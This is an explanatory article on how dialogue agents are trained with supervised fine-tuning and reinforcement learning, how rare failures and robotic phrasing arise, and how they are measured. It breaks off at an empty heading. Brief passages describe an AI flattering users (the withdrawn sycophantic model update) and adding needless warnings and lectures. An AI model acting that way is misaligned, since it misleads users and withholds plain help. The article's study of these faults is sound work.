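# Reinforcement Learning After Supervised Fine-Tuning: Rare Failures, Robotic Phrasing and Drift in Dialogue Agents

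## How a dialogue agent is trained

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT or the support assistant on a shop's website. Current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write a reply, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over replies to a given conversation, which researchers call the policy. Every stage of training changes only how probable each reply is.

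Developers train a dialogue agent in stages. Pretraining gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This sequence became standard after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Training has since become more elaborate, though the basic methods are still recognisably the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision, describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, and laboratories that train a set of specialist models with RL and then merge their skills into one model.

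One customer-service exchange illustrates what each stage does. A customer writes to an online shop: "My parcel was due on Tuesday and it still hasn't come. Where is it?"

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to reply to messages. Given the customer's message, it might well produce another complaint about a different parcel, because that is what comes next on a web page of complaints. Lambert gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

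SFT supplies the missing habit. A human writer, or nowadays quite often another language model, composes a good reply to the customer: "Sorry about that. Your parcel is at the Leeds depot and should reach you tomorrow before noon." Training then raises the probability of that reply. The quantity it minimises, the SFT loss, is the average negative log-probability of the example reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

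Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the example reply, $D$ the collection of examples, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Since the log of a product is a sum of logs, the loss splits into one term per token. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens the model rated least likely influence training most. Pretraining uses the same loss. Apart from the data, the main difference is that in SFT developers usually mask the customer's words, so the model is trained only to write replies.

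The number of SFT examples varies widely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build in 2024, was trained on around a million, most of them machine-written.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the example's words. Suppose the model gives "Leeds" a probability of one half at the point where the example names the depot. The loss is the same whether the other half goes to the wrong city or to a harmless rewording.

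### Where the scores come from

In RL, by contrast, the model writes the replies and something else gives each one a numerical score for training. A reply that the policy generates for this purpose is called a rollout. For the late parcel, one rollout might begin "We apologise for any inconvenience this may have caused" and another "Sorry, it's running late."

A training run needs far more scores than anyone could collect from people, and people tend to find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to score one. Developers therefore gather preference pairs, each consisting of a conversation, two replies to it, and a label for the better one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of four replies yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the team had 33,000 prompts.

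From such pairs they trained a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for a reply. The usual way to connect numbers to preferences is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

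A gap of zero between two replies' scores means that each should be preferred in half of comparisons. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring reply should be preferred in 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2, in 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the labels in the training data, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss depends only on gaps between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

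The resulting reward model is only roughly accurate. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, they trained reward models on the choices of four groups of contractors, and the models correctly predicted 69.6% of a fifth group's choices. That is close to the limit set by human disagreement, but it still means the models were wrong on roughly three comparisons in ten. RL will push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

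An alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies according to written instructions. Developers often hand the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the judge's score for the reply on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. For the parcel, a rubric could give 3 points for saying where it is, 2 for a delivery date and 1 for avoiding stock apologies. A reply that does the first two and still apologises for any inconvenience would score 5 out of 6. The attraction is that anyone can see where the sixth point went, which nobody can with a reward model's single number. On the benchmarks that researchers use to test reward models, though,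 Lambert reports that judges tend to trail purpose-trained reward models.

Commercial systems mix several such signals. OpenAI described its own process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after it withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT‑4o model. OpenAI starts from a pretrained base model, applies SFT on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs RL with rewards from a variety of sources. The considerations behind those rewards include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. Giving more weight to a reward for pleasant phrasing, for instance, lowers the relative influence of all the others.

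### Turning scores into a different model

Three algorithms come up again and again in this literature:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), which Ouyang and colleagues used, relies on a second network to predict how much reward to expect. It makes choices that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far any one update can move the probabilities.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples several replies to the same prompt and judges each against the rest of its group.
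- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs neither rollouts nor a separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of preference pairs and raises the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

Papers differ on whether DPO counts as RL. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classifies it as "off-policy RL", meaning RL on data that the current policy did not produce, whereas Rafailov and colleagues present it as a way to avoid RL. If RL means training on newly generated replies from the model itself, DPO is not RL, although it has the same mathematical objective.

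### The objective and its solution

That target has two parts. The first is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model from which RL began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

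KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows as the new policy favours replies to which the reference model assigns low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

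The problem has an exact solution. For each conversation,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and substitute that into the objective. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, and what remains is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy available. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward in the place of evidence.

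Return to the parcel, and suppose the SFT model has just two ways of opening its reply. It uses the stock phrase ("We apologise for any inconvenience") 90% of the time and the natural one ("Sorry, it's running late") 10% of the time. The reward is 0 for the stock phrase and 1 for the natural one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the natural phrase's share gets multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ before everything is rescaled:

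$$\pi^*(\text{natural}) = \frac{0.1 \times 7.39}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 7.39} \approx 0.45$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ the multiplier is $e^{4} \approx 54.6$, and the natural phrase rises to about 86%.

The natural phrase doesn't take over completely because a mixture of phrases scores higher. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that always used the natural phrase would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of $0.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.15$, for a total of about −0.15. The unchanged SFT model scores 0.1. Using the natural phrase 45% of the time scores about 0.25, the highest possible total.

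The formula contains the reward only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The formula also multiplies the SFT model's existing probabilities, so a reply with probability zero stays at zero. With the same reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.25$, a reply that the SFT model gives one time in a million rises only to about one in 18,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the best replies among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability.

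The formula describes the optimum of the standard objective, which real training only approximates. There are too many possible replies to list, so PPO and related algorithms work from samples, and they stop after a limited number of steps. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training models to reason drop the penalty entirely, so they use a different objective.

### Two kinds of leftover defect

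After SFT, the shop's agent usually handles the late parcel well, and some of its remaining failures are rare. A customer might mention, halfway through a long message, that the parcel contains insulin and that they took their last dose this morning. If the agent only says which depot the parcel is at and wishes them a pleasant day, it has failed badly, though it may see such a message once in many thousands of conversations. This is a long-tail failure, meaning one that is rare in ordinary use, either because the situation is rare or because the model seldom errs in it.

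Robotic phrasing is wording that is formulaic, repetitive or in the wrong register, even where the content is correct. The apology for any inconvenience is an example. A customer who sees it once will hardly notice, but the agent uses it in nine replies out of ten, whether the parcel is an hour late or lost, and the harm builds up through repetition.

The two defects also differ in how easily a developer can find them. Someone who reads ten replies will see the stock apology in about nine of them. The same reader would need to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem when their contractors flagged faults in the models' outputs. Common faults, such as ignoring the instruction or inventing facts, were frequent enough to compare across models. The other categories, including violent content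 and harmful advice, were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between any of the models.

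## Rare failures that supervised fine-tuning leaves

How often an agent fails in a given way depends on how often the situation arises and how often the agent errs once it has:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{situation})$$

A long-tail failure is one for which this product is small in ordinary use. There is no agreed threshold, but one conversation in a thousand is reasonable. The product also depends on who uses the agent. For example, messages about missed insulin doses are very rare for a parcel service but routine for a diabetes clinic.

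The rates in this table are invented, but they show how different two equally rare failures can be:

| Failure | Situation arises in | Agent errs in | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same question forever after mishearing a caller twice | 1 call in 1,000 | 3 cases in 5 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Misses an emergency in a routine chat | 1 chat in 20,000 | every case | 1 in 20,000 |
| Invents a refund policy | 1 chat in 10 | 1 case in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

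A tester who asks 100 refund questions has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester would find the missed emergency on the first try, but only if they thought to test for it. The loop may not be rare on some systems. In *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a voice agent got stuck retrying the same failed database call in 29% of spoken conversations.

How we divide queries into situations is partly a matter of choice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An agent that errs on one in a thousand refund questions overall might therefore err nearly every time on one particular phrasing.

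In a rare situation, it also matters whether the agent ever gets things right. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, distinguish an availability gap, where the model never produces the right behaviour however often it is sampled, from a reliability gap, where it sometimes does but usually doesn't. The missed emergency in the table is an availability gap, and the loop is a reliability gap. The refund agent has neither, since it answers correctly 999 times in 1,000. In Murphy and Saenz's simulated clinic, a model whose SFT data contained no high-risk cases never chose emergency treatment, while one whose data kept 30% of those cases chose it in 21% of rollouts. RL can only multiply probabilities the SFT model already has, so the two gaps need different remedies. However, sampling cannot prove that a model never produces a behaviour. In twelve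 samples, the number Murphy and Saenz drew per case, a behaviour with a 5% probability fails to appear 54% of the time.

### Why imitation leaves them in place

SFT minimises the average loss over examples, so a rare situation has little effect on it. Suppose messages like the insulin one make up one example in 10,000. A collection of 13,000 prompts, the size that Ouyang and colleagues used, would contain one or two of them on average, with a 27% chance of containing none. Even when one is included, if the model's log-loss on that reply is 50 higher than it needs to be, the average rises by only 0.005. Training can offset that by lowering the loss on each ordinary reply by 0.005.

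A context with little weight in the training data can still have a large influence, because the log-loss has no upper limit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, construct a model with one adjustable parameter shared by two contexts, a common one and one that occurs with probability $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in a reply. All $H$ tokens in the rare context pull the parameter in the same direction. Because each has weight $1/H$, their combined pull stays the same size however rare the context gets, and in this construction it is stronger than the pull of the common context. Training then fits the rare context and fits the common one badly, even with unlimited data. A large language model has billions of parameters, so fitting one context will seldom interfere this much with fitting another. A situation that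 is missing from the data has no pull at all.

Imitation data also lacks bad replies. Suppose every refund example gives customers "thirty" days, and the model has learned to give that word a probability of 0.999. The word then adds only about 0.001 to the loss, and training raises its score in proportion to the remaining 0.001. Learning has almost stopped, but the model still invents a policy about once in a thousand draws. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other words, whereas methods that score or compare replies can directly lower the probability of a false answer such as "sixty".

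The remaining cause is a mismatch between training and use that researchers call exposure bias. During SFT the model always continues text that a competent writer produced, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. The looping agent is an example. Skilled human agents rarely ask for an order number twice in identical words, so the SFT data contains few examples of what to do after that has happened. Once the model has asked twice, the repeated question is the most prominent pattern in its context, and a third copy is a likely continuation.

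### Compounding error

The classic result on this problem comes from robotics and games. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that imitates an expert over a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Then the learner's total expected cost $J(\hat\pi)$ can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length:

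$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never visited, where $\varepsilon$ does not bound its error rate. In the worst case it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, and there are at most $T$ of those. Multiplying $T\varepsilon$ by $T$ gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

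An agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each turn will average 0.2 bad turns in a 20-turn conversation if its mistakes don't affect later turns. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 2. These averages rise to 0.4 and about 7 in a 40-turn conversation.

The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes nothing about recovery from mistakes. It is also tight, since growth this fast does occur in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that growth is linear when two conditions hold: the expert could get back on track within a few steps of a mistake, and the learner's error rate is low in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, works towards the second condition. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done at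 each point, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. For the shop's agent, people would write the right next reply in the middle of conversations that the agent had already botched.

Later theory is more favourable to plain imitation, under some conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed imitation with the log-loss, the loss used in SFT. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and the learner can represent the expert exactly, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most linearly with the length of the text. When experts vary their replies, as human writers do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless recovery is possible. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that the learner can represent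 the expert. Next-token training can then produce a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows with the length of the text. This can happen even without exposure bias, whose practical importance is still disputed, as Jiang and colleagues note.

### Do dialogue agents compound their errors?

In a conversation, unlike in the racing game that Ross and Bagnell used as one of their tests, the other party can point out a mistake. A caller can say, "No, I said seven." Linguists call this repair, and if agents handled it well, most mistakes would take only a turn or two to fix. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested five models on four-turn conversations that included unanswerable questions and attempts at repair, and found that each model was unreliable in a different way.

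The largest experiment on the wider problem is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). They split instructions from standard benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance fell from 90% when models got the whole instruction at once to 65% when they got it in pieces. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, and most of the loss came from a wider gap between the best and worst runs on the same task. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at an answer too early and then rely on their earlier wrong answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report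 that addressing it recovers much of the lost performance.

Experiments that insert errors into a conversation give more direct evidence that errors lead to further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and asked for a running total at each turn. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering were not. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers, and over 75% of the models' own errors repeated a wrong answer already in the conversation.

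Noticing the error doesn't always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) looked at cases where a model had correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than they would have without the draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual level. Being told where the error is seems to help more. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could often correct a mistake once they knew where it was.

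The experiments suggest that an error rate measured on clean conversation histories will often be too low for conversations in which the agent has already made a mistake. They don't show that SFT alone is responsible, because many of the models had also been through RL or DPO. Nor is $T^2\varepsilon$ a forecast for dialogue, since customers correct agents, many different replies are acceptable, and a single mistake rarely ruins everything after it.

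### What a clean test proves

Testers who see no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% level:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

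After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day at a million conversations a day. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take three million clean tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical.

The formula's limit is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of conversations as real use, and that the grader catches every failure. Testing 100 rewordings of each of 30 scripts is closer to running 30 independent tests than 3,000. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

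Many safety tests take only one reply to each prompt, which reveals little about rare errors on that prompt. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

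### Ways to find and forecast rare failures

In targeted search, often called red teaming, people or other models write prompts, keep the ones that cause failures, and write more like them. This is the natural way to find a missed emergency. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method cannot measure how often failures occur, because it deliberately departs from the ordinary mix of prompts.

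Importance sampling recovers the frequency for a given prompt. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model $q$, and then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model, $k$ is the number of samples, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if reply $y_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to write a harmful reply as the original model is, that reply counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where plain sampling would most likely find no failures. The method requires access to the model's internals.

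Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures using only the model's replies. They write a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, the search finds the worst tenth of prompts, then explores around those to find the worst tenth again, and after four rounds it has reached the worst one in 10,000. They used this method to measure runaway length and endless repetition, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts come from random numbers mapped to tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

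Failures like the loop only appear over several turns, so testing for them requires a conversation partner. Developers can use a simulated user, which is a language model given a goal and some facts to reveal. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and developers can instruct it to mumble, change its mind or mention chest pain in passing. But simulated users don't behave entirely like real ones. Laban and colleagues found simulation errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, but their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information in the end and seldom wandered off topic, so the researchers think real conversations go worse.

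Monitoring real use is the only way to find failures in situations that nobody thought to simulate, but it finds them only after they have affected someone. When failures are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is a failure, a classifier that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations will produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million conversations. Reviewers would read more than a hundred flagged conversations for each real failure, and they would still need a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate what the classifier misses. OpenAI's deployment simulation method tests models before release on conversation contexts resembling real use. According to Eshra and colleagues, it too becomes imprecise once a behaviour is rare enough.

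Forecasting is an attempt to predict failures that testers have not yet seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query triggers a bad behaviour, even if no sampled reply has shown it. They found that the highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries trigger the behaviour with a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 0.1% with at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the fitted pattern, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about −2.7 and then −1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 would trigger the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

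When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of settings, they underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time. Each forecast rests on the ten riskiest test queries, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. It also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, so a forecast based on refund questions won't predict what happens when someone mentions insulin.

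### Why averages hide the tail

If emergencies make up one chat in 20,000, an agent that fails all of them loses 0.005 percentage points of its average score. A new version that handles ordinary chats 0.1 points better but can no longer handle any emergencies will look like an improvement. Murphy and Saenz deliberately produced such a case by training a model on SFT data with too few emergencies. The model scored +0.337 on average and −0.285 on the high-risk patients.

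The remedy is to report each important subgroup separately, along with the number of tests behind it. That number is often very small. One of Murphy and Saenz's main test sets contained 2 high-risk cases out of 60, and the larger one they used for the model with too few emergencies contained 14 out of 200. A model could pass all 14 and still plausibly have a failure rate of 19%. To show that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies, a developer needs about 300 emergency conversations without a failure. The shop would have to wait for six million chats to collect that many. Developers therefore have to write or simulate most of these cases. If they also want an overall failure rate, they have to weight the results by how often each situation arises.

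## Robotic phrasing and where it comes from

Robotic phrasing covers several different faults, and the customer with the late parcel could meet all of them in one afternoon:

- Stock phrases are ready-made expressions that fit almost any message, such as "I understand your frustration".
- Repetition within a conversation is the same wording turn after turn, for instance an identical offer of further help at the end of every reply.
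- Wrong register is language that belongs to another situation. "Kindly be advised that your consignment has incurred a delay" suits a shipping notice, and headings suit a report. Neither suits a chat.
- Needless hedging and lecturing give the customer warnings or advice they have no use for, such as a suggestion to order earlier next time.
- Sameness across conversations means that thousands of customers with different troubles get nearly the same reply.

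A customer whose parcel is lost may find "I understand your frustration" polite the first time. If the agent writes it in ten successive replies to that customer, something is clearly wrong, although each reply would look fine alone. The repetition is harder to notice when the agent writes the phrase once to each of ten customers, because only someone who reads all ten conversations, or a customer who contacts the shop often, will see it.

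The usual RL reward scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't favour variety across conversations. If ten different openings would each score 1, an agent that rotates through all ten and an agent that always uses the same one both average 1. Repetition within a conversation is easier to penalise because the scorer's input includes the earlier turns.

Whether a repeated phrase is a fault also depends on context. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By this definition, an agent that gives a tracking number in every reply about a parcel has no tic. The paper's categories include canned empathy, which is generic reassurance that stays the same whatever the person has disclosed.

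### Naturalness, diversity, warmth and correctness

Wording is natural if a competent person could plausibly use it in the same situation. Researchers often measure related qualities instead, and the differences matter when a developer chooses what to reward.

Diversity is how much the replies in a set differ from one another. A base model that answers a complaint with a different complaint each time has high diversity but is useless as an agent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each training stage. On story prompts, an LLM judge preferred the fully trained models to the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less diverse in meaning. Versions trained by RL alone, with no reward for writing, were about as diverse as the base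 model and won about half of their comparisons.

Much robotic phrasing is a failed attempt at warmth, meaning the expression of care. But a reply can sound natural without being especially warm, as in "Sorry, it's running late, it should be with you by noon." Sounding more human isn't always an improvement. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like output in many settings.

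Correctness is also separate from natural phrasing, since an agent can name the wrong depot in natural English. Wu and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. Counting phrases of praise measures only wording. To find sycophancy, someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the facts supported.

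### Measures of robotic phrasing

The simplest measure compares how often a model uses a phrase with how often people do. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, define a frequency ratio for each word or phrase $p$:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

In 2,000 pieces of fiction from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", counted with small words removed, was 1,192 times as frequent. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as human text did.

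The habits with the largest ratios aren't necessarily the most annoying. A phrase that people write once in a billion words has a ratio of 1,000 if a model writes it once in a million, but few readers would see it. "It's not X, it's Y" is already common in human writing, so a ratio of 6.3 adds many sentences. The ratio also depends on the human text used for comparison. For example, a shop's agent greatly overuses the word "parcel" when measured against general English.

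Wu and colleagues therefore want a human baseline with the same purpose and register. They also want two figures for each phrase: the share of replies that contain it, and the share of all replies in which an annotator judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. If 300 of 1,000 replies contain "I understand your frustration", and the customer had shown no frustration in 240 of those, the figures are 30% and 24%.

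Repetition can be measured without a human baseline. A common measure, distinct-$n$, divides the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ words) in a text by the total number of n-grams. "I understand your frustration" contains three word pairs, all different, so its distinct-2 score is 1. If ten replies all consist of that sentence, each scores 1 on its own, but pooled together they contain 30 word pairs, of which only 3 are different, and score 0.1.

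Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so a fair comparison has to correct for length. A few broken texts can also distort the count. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of English and Czech text, some of the most frequent four-word sequences in the Czech half came from Gemini models that got stuck in loops.

A further measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt coincide. If the possible replies have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, it is

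$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The shop's agent opens with the stock apology 90% of the time and a natural phrase 10% of the time, so its collision probability, the chance that two replies open the same way, is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. The reciprocal, about 1.2, is the number of equally likely openings that would give the same probability. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide a model's collision probability by that of human respondents. On survey questions, three of the four tuned models they started from had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so the models were not always less varied than people.

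*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applied the same idea to names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without a countermeasure, two characters picked at random shared a name about 7% of the time. When the researchers gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models concentrated on new names, so counting only the listed names would have made the countermeasure look successful.

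All these measures treat two differently worded replies as different, even when they mean the same thing. Semantic clustering tries to correct this by sampling several replies to one question and grouping those with the same meaning, but the result depends heavily on the grouping rule. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten replies to each of 790 factual questions and grouped them in two ways. The main rule joined two replies if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, which tests spelling more than meaning. It put all ten replies in one group for 40% of questions. The other rule used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It put all ten replies in one group for 79% of questions.

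The letter-pair figure also depends on the length of the replies. On 50 of the questions, it was 32% when Liu cut replies off at 40 tokens and 8% when the limit was 200. Such percentages can only be compared between models tested in the same way.

Human judgement is the obvious alternative, and it is less consistent than one might hope. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts what they meant by "slop", a popular term for low-quality machine-written text. From the answers they built a taxonomy with three themes:

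| Theme | What annotators look for |
|---|---|
| Information utility | Little substance for the length, irrelevance |
| Information quality | Factual errors, bias |
| Style quality | Repetition and templates, incoherence, unsuitable tone |

Only the last row is robotic phrasing. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and answers to search queries. They agreed fairly well on which passages were bad, with 64% to 80% of highlighted passages overlapping. Their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa for tone was 0.01, although a statistic less affected by how common a label is gave 0.24. Shaib and colleagues also found that language models could not reliably identify slop. Asking judges whether a reply "sounds robotic" is therefore likely to produce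 noisy labels, and asking about specific faults in specific passages will probably work better.

### Human, base-model and tuned-model text

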